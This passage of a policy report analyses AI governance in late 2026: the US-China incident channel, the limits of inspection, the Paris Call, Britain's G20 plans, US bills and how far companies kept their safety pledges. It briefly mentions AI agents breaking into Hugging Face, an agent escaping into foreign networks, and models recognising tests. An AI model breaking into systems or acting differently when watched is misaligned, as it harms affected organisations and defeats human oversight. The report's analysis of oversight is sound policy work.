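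China's support for the UN posed no risk to its companies as long as no UN body could inspect them. Its general support for oversight, like its signature at Bletchley, is therefore weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

In trade talks with China in New York on 20 September, American negotiators proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety incidents, according to ifeng's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this round of talks the first US-China dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism.

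On 26 September, after Xi's visit, the two governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

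The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's announcement still called it artificial intelligence.

Both countries had in effect accepted, between themselves, a small part of the Call that neither had signed:

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | United States and China |
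|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | A channel between the two governments |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with independent evaluators | In November, the United States expected to exchange methods |
| International institution | States explore creating one | Not part of the announced agreement |
| Thresholds of capability | States meet when a model crosses one | Not part of the announced agreement |

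Trump agreed to a telephone line to Beijing within days of rejecting a globalist scheme. At the same summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Accepting the line is consistent with rejecting the scheme if he objects to limits, or to bodies that other countries could influence, since the line involves neither.

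The incidents did not change the American position on rules, but Washington did propose a way of handling such incidents about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told ifeng that unofficial US-China talks had already discussed a notification mechanism. So the incidents probably made an existing proposal more urgent, which may be the more common way for events to produce political will.

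### What happened in November

Chinese officials involved in the talks wanted the next round to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, according to 玉渊谭天. They also wanted to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what should follow if it fails to report. Agreeing on consequences would bring reporting through the channel closer to an obligation.

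Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the purpose differently on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

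Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. If the report is accurate, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September. But the guardrails have no published content, so they commit neither side to anything.

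It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the law scholar Gilad Abiri, with a note that the next dialogue was still set for November. The Shenzhen summit may have replaced the round, or the round may have been postponed. Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is the subject of the Call's first demand.

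The United States also tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained among the main disputes. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the truce. Making the AI dialogue part of trade talks has an advantage because both governments want those talks to continue, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue just when an incident made it necessary.

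### What an inspector could check

A shared limit on AI would need ways for each side to verify that the other is complying. How well verification could work depends on what the agreement limits.

| What an agreement might cover | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' sales and the number installed at declared sites | Smuggled chips, older stocks and undeclared domestic production |
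| Data centres | Location, size and electricity use | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Records of chip use, if inspectors can trust them | Runs split between sites or disguised as ordinary work |
| Evaluations | How a model performs on agreed tests | Unreleased models, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |

Chips are the best place to start, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Large data centres, such as the one-gigawatt campus planned in France, are also hard to hide. But public data on AI supercomputers cover only a small part of the world's computing clusters. A treaty would require far better records than anyone outside governments and companies has.

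Inspections help only at sites that inspectors know about. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres and inspectors visit five of them at random each month. If one of the 20 is hosting a forbidden training run, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of visiting it in any month and an 82 per cent chance of visiting it at least once in six months. If the run is at an undeclared site, the chance is zero, and the inspectors need intelligence or satellite images to find it.

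It is harder to check what a data centre is computing. Training a model and serving millions of customers use similar chips, and developers now improve models partly by giving them more computing power for each problem. Limits on the size of a training run also weaken with time. The interim scientific report of 2024 estimated that algorithms were becoming 1.5 to 3 times more efficient each year. At those rates, a developer could use 11 to 44 per cent of the permitted computing power to match a model trained at the limit two years earlier. The limit would have to fall regularly, and each reduction would need a new agreement.

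Evaluations come closest to measuring the danger itself. But a developer can submit one model for testing and keep a more capable one for its own use. Tests also miss hazards, especially when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Inspectors from a rival country who can examine a model well enough to assess its risks may also learn how to copy or attack it, so more thorough inspections require each government to trust the inspectors more.

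An international institution of the kind the Call proposes could reduce this last problem by employing inspectors from neither country, but it could not remove the others. It could also do little about American and Chinese chips while the two governments refuse to discuss them. Chips are the easiest thing to count, but they are also what Washington and Beijing are least willing to negotiate over. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that controls on chip exports were not on the agenda.

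### Why distrust favours a narrow channel

Sun told ifeng that competition between the US and China was too intense for a comprehensive agreement on AI governance or an AI "grand bargain". He thought the two countries should address topics separately, on a reciprocal basis. He also thought a notification mechanism was technically feasible if they first agreed on its scope and contacts. It might become their first mechanism for managing an AI crisis.

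The reasoning is sound, because an honest country loses less when its rival breaks a reporting agreement than when its rival breaks a shared limit. If one country keeps a limit and the other secretly breaks it, the honest country falls behind. As the race models showed, a government that expects this will not restrain itself. A country that reports incidents when its rival doesn't suffers some embarrassment and reveals a weakness, but its companies fall no further behind. A government can therefore try a channel before it trusts its rival, and close the channel if the rival abuses it.

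The recipient of a warning can also check part of it. If Beijing reports that a Chinese agent has escaped and entered an American network, American engineers can look for traces of it there without access to a Chinese data centre. Such checks work less well for an incident that stays inside the reporting country, which may be the kind that other countries most need to learn from.

A channel is most useful for preventing one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in its systems and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that the other government would report 80 per cent of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of attacks. A message saying it was an accident then raises the chance that it was one from 50 to 80 per cent, and silence lowers it to 20 per cent. If the other government lied after 60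 per cent of attacks, a message would raise the chance only to 57 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a channel can be useful between governments that sometimes lie to each other, and that it loses most of its value if they lie often.

Regular, accurate reports of minor incidents would make a report of a serious one easier to believe. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington and Beijing should get used to talking before a crisis occurs. The article appeared as the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Incident reports could also help governments negotiate rules later, because Chinese officials are right that governments can't regulate a risk well without collecting cases of it.

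A channel only begins to work after something has gone wrong, though, so it cannot stop an unsafe release. The tests in the Call are supposed to find the problem before then. If an accident does its damage within minutes, even a prompt warning may come too late to help much.

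## November and December 2026: companies sign beside governments in Paris

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents, President Macron held a meeting on AI safety in Paris. About 50 people attended in person or by video, including heads of government, executives of the main AI companies and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Companies and governments together signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security, whereas in Seoul in 2024 they had made their promises in separate texts.

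### Who signed

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and names nine governments and nine companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

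Compared with the Dutch list, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also names four civil society signatories, among them LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Canadians noted that the text was still open to new endorsements, which would explain why the Dutch list has three more governments but not why it lacks Sakana AI. Most early press reports used the shorter list of governments.

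The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron exaggerated when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" the participants.

Only five of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the three Chinese developers that had joined the Seoul commitments signed the Paris Call. Of the governments that signed, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also been on the first list of September's Call for Control. France, Britain and Japan had not, so the Paris Call added three important AI powers, though far fewer states signed it than the September call.

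### What they promised

The Paris Call is worded more firmly than the Bletchley Declaration, whose strongest verb was "resolve". Its signatories "commit", or are "committed", to something nine times. They "recognize" or "acknowledge" something five times, often where a promise would have demanded the most of them.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only acknowledge or explore |
|---|---|---|
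| Evaluation | Establishing a common framework and publishing findings that are not sensitive | The role of existing networks in making results comparable |
| Safety standards | "Strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | That incentives "can be used" to encourage safe design |
| Large-scale damage | Nothing | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible |
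| Developers' models | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks, and building shutdown mechanisms | The risk that users remove a model's safeguards |
| Companies' own governance | "Working on" a clear structure with independent oversight | The importance of monitoring, internal testing and protection for researchers |
| Incidents | Information sharing and early warning in general | The value of better reporting, and of "exploring whether" a cooperation mechanism would help |
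| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | Nothing |

The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It focuses on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would be useful because two companies can both report that a model passed its safety tests even when the tests had little in common. But the text sets no deadline and doesn't define which findings are too sensitive to publish.

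The promise of "strict compliance", the toughest-sounding in the text, covers only standards that a national authority has set or recognised, so it requires little in a country without such standards. Britain, for instance, still had no dedicated AI law when it signed.

Developers made a more concrete promise about shutting models down. Their shutdown mechanisms have to work during training and internal use as well as after release. That covers accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies signed. The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The text also includes no rule for when a developer must use the mechanisms. In Seoul, companies had at least promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose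 themselves.

The commitment to independent evaluation is more qualified. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders run a few tests could reasonably claim to have kept this commitment without changing anything.

The incident clause is weak considering what had happened that summer. The signatories see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, but no company promises to report an incident to anyone within a given time. The United States and China had gone further by agreeing to set up a channel.

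The whistleblower clause commits governments to providing channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are in the United States, whose government did not sign. A French or Canadian official could listen to an engineer in San Francisco but do little to protect her job.

The official Dutch and French versions list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the official Canadian version omits it. The difference has no practical effect yet because none of the three commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

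### Why companies signed and Washington did not

The text offers AI companies something they want by calling for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and presenting clearer liability laws as a source of legal certainty. Large developers have asked for similar things at home. According to *Le projet de loi sur la sécurité de l'IA proposé par Anthropic*, a summary of a Politico report from October, Anthropic drafted an American bill that would let the government block a dangerous model, but only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake. The bill might also stop individual states from imposing stricter rules. A company may prefer a single, fairly demanding rule that it helped write to many rules written by others.

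Reputation is another likely motive. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has an interest in standing beside heads of government and promising to do better. Access to the European market may matter too, since the EU already regulates general-purpose models and developers that sell there need good relations with European officials. But Google and Meta also sell in Europe and have reputations to protect, so these motives can't have been decisive for every company.

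Companies probably signed mainly because the promises required little new of them. Many developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models, and the Paris Call repeatedly refers to existing practices. American companies had also promised much the same to their own government. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House and major developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September. In early December the White House's AI task force gave companies until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees.

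The American government cannot have objected to everything in the Paris Call, because it was itself asking its companies for outside evaluation, with dates that the Paris text lacks. This supports the earlier inference that Washington cares more about who sets the rules than about whether companies have any. It isn't conclusive, because the White House might also have rejected parts of the Paris Call on their merits. The Paris Call credits the Call for Control with laying groundwork for cooperation, seven weeks after Trump had denounced "globalist" control of AI, and it favours laws that assign responsibility for harm across borders.

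### No shared limits and no penalties

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power and contains no shared limits on risk, Stanciuc reports. During the General Assembly in September, CeSIA had already joined two other groups in urging governments to set one such limit, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without people directing the work (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)).

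Without a shared limit, companies can make the same promises and still accept very different levels of risk. Suppose one company releases a model if it thinks the chance of it causing a major disaster is below 1 per cent, and another insists on 0.01 per cent. Both can test their models, publish the results, install a shutdown mechanism and keep every promise in the Paris Call, although the first is willing to expose the public to a hundred times as much risk as the second.

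Macron argued for the text by saying that governments and companies have to act together, and that they had agreed on three practical priorities: public and independent assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts, and responsibility for developers. The declaration describes itself more modestly as laying foundations. There is a good argument for laying them before setting limits, because nobody can enforce a limit on risk without an agreed way to measure it. In the example above, common tests would at least expose the difference between the two companies. A strict limit might also have left Macron with hardly any companies willing to sign.

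Safety groups disagreed about whether to accept this. AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in calling for limits on recursive self-improvement, is on the Canadian list of signatories.

Governments have been doing preparatory work for some time, which weakens the organisers' case. The Paris Call still contains none of the proposals for risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul hoped to have ready by February 2025.

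Even a shared limit would need a penalty, or at least a body that could declare a breach. The Paris Call has neither, so only the risk to their reputations would hold companies to their promises. That risk enforces cheap promises better than expensive ones. If a company had a 50 per cent chance of being publicly caught breaking a promise, and would lose $100 million in business if it were, its expected loss would be $50 million. It would keep a promise to publish test results if that cost $5 million, but it would break a promise to delay a model if the delay cost $200 million. For the company to accept the delay, its loss from being caught would have to exceed $400 million.

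The White House's arrangement has the same gap. LaCasse calls its deadlines binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Still, a date makes a breach much easier to see. A reporter can ask a company on 1 January 2027 whether it has an outside evaluator, but there is no particular day on which anyone can say the Paris signatories have failed to establish a common framework.

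### Britain's change of position

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025. In November 2026, Britain signed a Paris text that the United States did not. This is evidence against the theory that Britain simply follows Washington on AI, although it doesn't settle whether Britain did so in 2025, under a different prime minister.

The change may also be smaller than it looks. In 2025 ministers complained that the declaration was vague on governance and weak on national security. The Paris Call mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though only briefly, whereas the 2025 text mentioned none of them. A government whose objection about security was sincere could therefore sign the new text without contradicting itself.

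Other actions show more clearly that Britain's priorities have changed. Andy Burnham told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. He wanted common global principles and standards that would provide transparency and access (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He also said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as pitching Britain as an honest broker.

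Burnham's language became more urgent at the end of November. On the 29th, the AI Security Institute wrote to him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that he read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, had made the subject less abstract. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished.

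The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he wants from a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the G20 summit:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
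4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Most of this is already in the Paris Call. The "line in the sand" is the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Almost anyone could accept that, including companies that disagree completely about which experiments endanger human control. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards, and much will depend on them. If they specify tests and the results that should stop a release, they could supply what CeSIA found missing.

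Britain has backed the plan with another £500 million in its latest budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has promised an agreement with a name and a date. Because failure to deliver it would be obvious, that promise is a better sign of political will than Britain's signature in Paris.

He has been less willing to legislate. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). A reasonable argument for this is that rules in one medium-sized market might drive companies away without making frontier models much safer. But Britain will be asking other countries to let independent experts check their developers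 when it hasn't required this of companies at home, including Google DeepMind. A domestic law would be stronger evidence that Britain would accept economic harm.

The Manchester summit is in November 2027, which leaves only about a year for twenty governments to negotiate. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, lists other obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from companies and disagreements within Britain. AI could also advance considerably in that year. If the length of programming task that AI can complete kept doubling every four to five months, the rate Bengio's team found in 2025, it would grow five- to sevenfold before the leaders met.

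### The Dumfries House Principles

Another set of promises appeared in Britain on 4 December. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks to turn the meeting into a text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the ten principles, under which AI should serve people and the environment, developers should be prudent at the frontier, humans should remain accountable, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly.

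Accounts differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The foundation refers to people who contributed, including participants from those companies and Amazon. Faisal (2026) states in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The foundation ran the talks, so its account is the most reliable. By that account, the companies helped write the principles and publicly welcomed them, which is weaker support than signing the Paris Call.

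The principles are also less specific. The foundation says they do not prescribe a regulatory system and are meant to help people ask the right questions. Google stayed out of the Paris Call, with its disclosures and shutdown mechanisms, but its AI laboratory helped draft these principles, which ask for prudence. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at the launch that AI should be a tool for science and not an autonomous entity to which people risk ceding control. He may well believe this, but the principles give outsiders no way to check whether his company acts on it.

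### What American politics allows

The president could have joined the Paris Call without asking Congress, because a political declaration creates no legal obligation. He can also make some legally binding executive agreements alone, if his constitutional powers or an existing law cover the subject. Only a treaty needs the Senate's consent, so that requirement does not explain why the United States stayed out of the Paris Call or did not back the International AI Safety Report.

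But a later president can usually undo what an earlier one did alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice. Signing an agreement also doesn't normally let a president make companies do something that no American law requires. If an AI agreement needed inspectors with a right to enter data centres, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law.

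Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are more familiar to voters than the risk of losing control of AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few races but that strong legislation is now much more likely.

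Members had put forward three main proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
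| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any of these proposals would bind American developers more tightly than the Paris Call. They would also apply to Google and Meta, whether or not those companies had signed anything. The last proposal allows the kind of limit that CeSIA wants, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

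A domestic law could make international agreement easier. Much of the economic argument against signing is the fear that the rules will bind only one side. Once American companies had to pass tests at home, an international standard with similar tests would cost them little more and would subject their foreign rivals to testing too. The administration would then have a commercial reason to want such a standard.

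Trump could still veto any of the bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Some concerns cross party lines. LaCasse notes that in November Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, jointly urged the White House to protect infrastructure and banks from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Cyber defence is much easier for both parties to support than a regulator with power over releases. Industry is also lobbying over the details, and Anthropic reportedly wants to restrict state rules, which conflicts with all three proposals.

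### What to expect in Florida

The next opportunity for governments to sign something is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump is hosting at his resort in Doral, near Miami. Its three themes, which do not include safety, are economic growth, affordable energy and innovation through technology. The technology theme includes support for "super intelligence" that benefits everyone (Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026)).

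The British intend to have their proposed standards ready for discussion before the leaders arrive, but they are unlikely to make much progress on them at the summit. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and that the summit might mainly be a chance for Trump and Xi to meet. Trump has since said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A meeting between them could give some content to the "minimum guardrails" they reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen, even if the G20 as a whole agrees on nothing about AI safety.

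The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a common text in Miami and again in Manchester. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both countries. Of the G20's 19 member countries, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris Call. Burnham could instead collect signatures from willing governments and companies, as Macron did. He would probably get a stricter text that way, but without the United States and China it would depend on developers choosing to follow it.

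## What the reports and signatures have changed

Governments and campaigners collect signatures hoping that signing a promise will change how the signer behaves. Researchers have tested whether it does mainly on companies, because the declarations that governments sign contain little that anyone could check. The effect of reports is even harder to test, since a government can act on a report it never backed, or back one and do nothing.

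### What companies did with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included having outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using documents it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

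The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Eleven of the sixteen scored nothing for protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, under agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a company that kept its promise without saying so could score zero. A company with good security has some reason to keep quiet about it. Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but they also do this to sell them. Eight earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images although they made no models that produce either.

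The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a known date. Twelve of the twenty have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, but so did five others.

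A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could do much better with what the industry already knows, although it may be unfair to hold such a young industry to the standards of a nuclear plant. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that.

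Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from seven companies. Of the 306 changes that altered the substance of an existing commitment, 75 per cent weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to just under half of all changes when the 173 new commitments are included.

Readers would have had trouble noticing these changes. When companies published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 64 per cent of the substantive changes, including 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had sharpened its definitions but dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research. Language models did much of Zhu's coding of the changes and no second person checked it, though the models agreed well on whether a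 change was substantive and whether it was a weakening or a strengthening.

The most important retreat has been from companies' pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges by July 2026. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, an exception that the Seoul commitments did not contain. Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and is not neutral, but the revised policies are public.

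This is the best evidence in the compliance record for the economic argument. Most companies kept the promise to publish a document, which required little of them, but the leading ones retreated from the promise to stop. Keeping that promise could have lost them their lead, and the reason they gave for retreating is the one the race models predict.

### Who signs in the first place

These scores don't measure the effect of signing, because companies tend to sign what they already meant to do. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 intend to test their models for dangerous capabilities and 40 do not. Fifty of the first group and ten of the second sign a promise to test. If every company then does what it had already intended, 83 per cent of the signatories will test their models, against 25 per cent of the others. The promise will look effective because of that gap, even though it changed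 no company's behaviour.

Both sets of company promises show signs of this. The seven companies that signed first at the White House averaged 69 per cent in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. METR counts three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that had published detailed policies before they signed in Seoul, so the Seoul promises can have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

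Comparing companies that signed with those that did not gives only limited evidence of what signing changed. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, seven signed in Seoul, and five of those have a safety framework. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no framework. But both are Chinese, and so is Z.ai, which signed and has no framework either. A company's home country explains the difference about as well as whether it signed.

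The timing of publication is better evidence. Zhu's collection includes a draft framework from xAI dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the Seoul promise fell due. If xAI had been going to write the framework anyway, it had no particular reason to produce a draft that day. The deadline probably changed when xAI published, and may be why it published at all. Most of the promises that governments have signed on AI have no date, so they can't be tested this way.

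### Why governments get high marks

Governments appear to keep their promises on AI much better than companies do. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) puts G7 members' average compliance with their AI promises at 92 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for G7 promises on all subjects. He concludes that G7 governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits.

That average covers four of the 57 promises on AI that the leaders made between 2018 and 2024. Kirton's colleagues at the University of Toronto choose a few promises from each summit and search public sources for what each member did afterwards. A member gets 100 per cent for full compliance, 50 for partial and 0 for none. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) explains the method. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) and the G20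 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) give further scores.

| Summit | What leaders promised on AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2019 | To "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
| G20, 2023 | To promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI" | 100% |
| G7, 2024 | To work for AI that promotes inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
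| G7, 2025 | To sustain investment in helping smaller firms adopt AI | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | To use AI for secure and affordable energy | 88% |

Most of these promises are easy to keep. All 20 G20 members, including Russia, China and the United States, got full marks for the promise of further discussions. None of the promises in the table limits a frontier model or calls for testing one.

The lowest of the 20 scores from the 2025 summit, 31 per cent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap on critical minerals containing minimum criteria. It was one of the few assessed promises that named a product someone could ask to see. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the AI promises scored highly more because they were easy to keep than because governments are reliable.

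The G7 also launched a reporting framework in February 2025 to make companies' conduct easier to check, and 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. A company could describe how it managed risk without naming any risk it faced. The version of the framework released in May 2026 is an improvement.

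Governments' signatures also don't always predict their conduct. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call but later took action on outside evaluators, while France signed at Bletchley and did not change course.

### Influence that needed no signature

California's Senate Bill 53 is the best-documented case of expert advice becoming AI law. The state enacted it on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

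According to the official record, California's SB 53 drew on experts other than those led by Bengio. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a working group to draft a policy for frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 53 sought to implement that group's recommendations, and its account of the bill's origins mentions no international report. The vetoed bill included a duty to report incidents months before the first full International AI Safety Report came out.

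The working group's text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared five months after Bengio's International AI Safety Report and covers some of the same topics, so the group may well have used it. But a citation would prove only that the group had read Bengio's report. Showing influence would require identifying a provision that would have been different without it.

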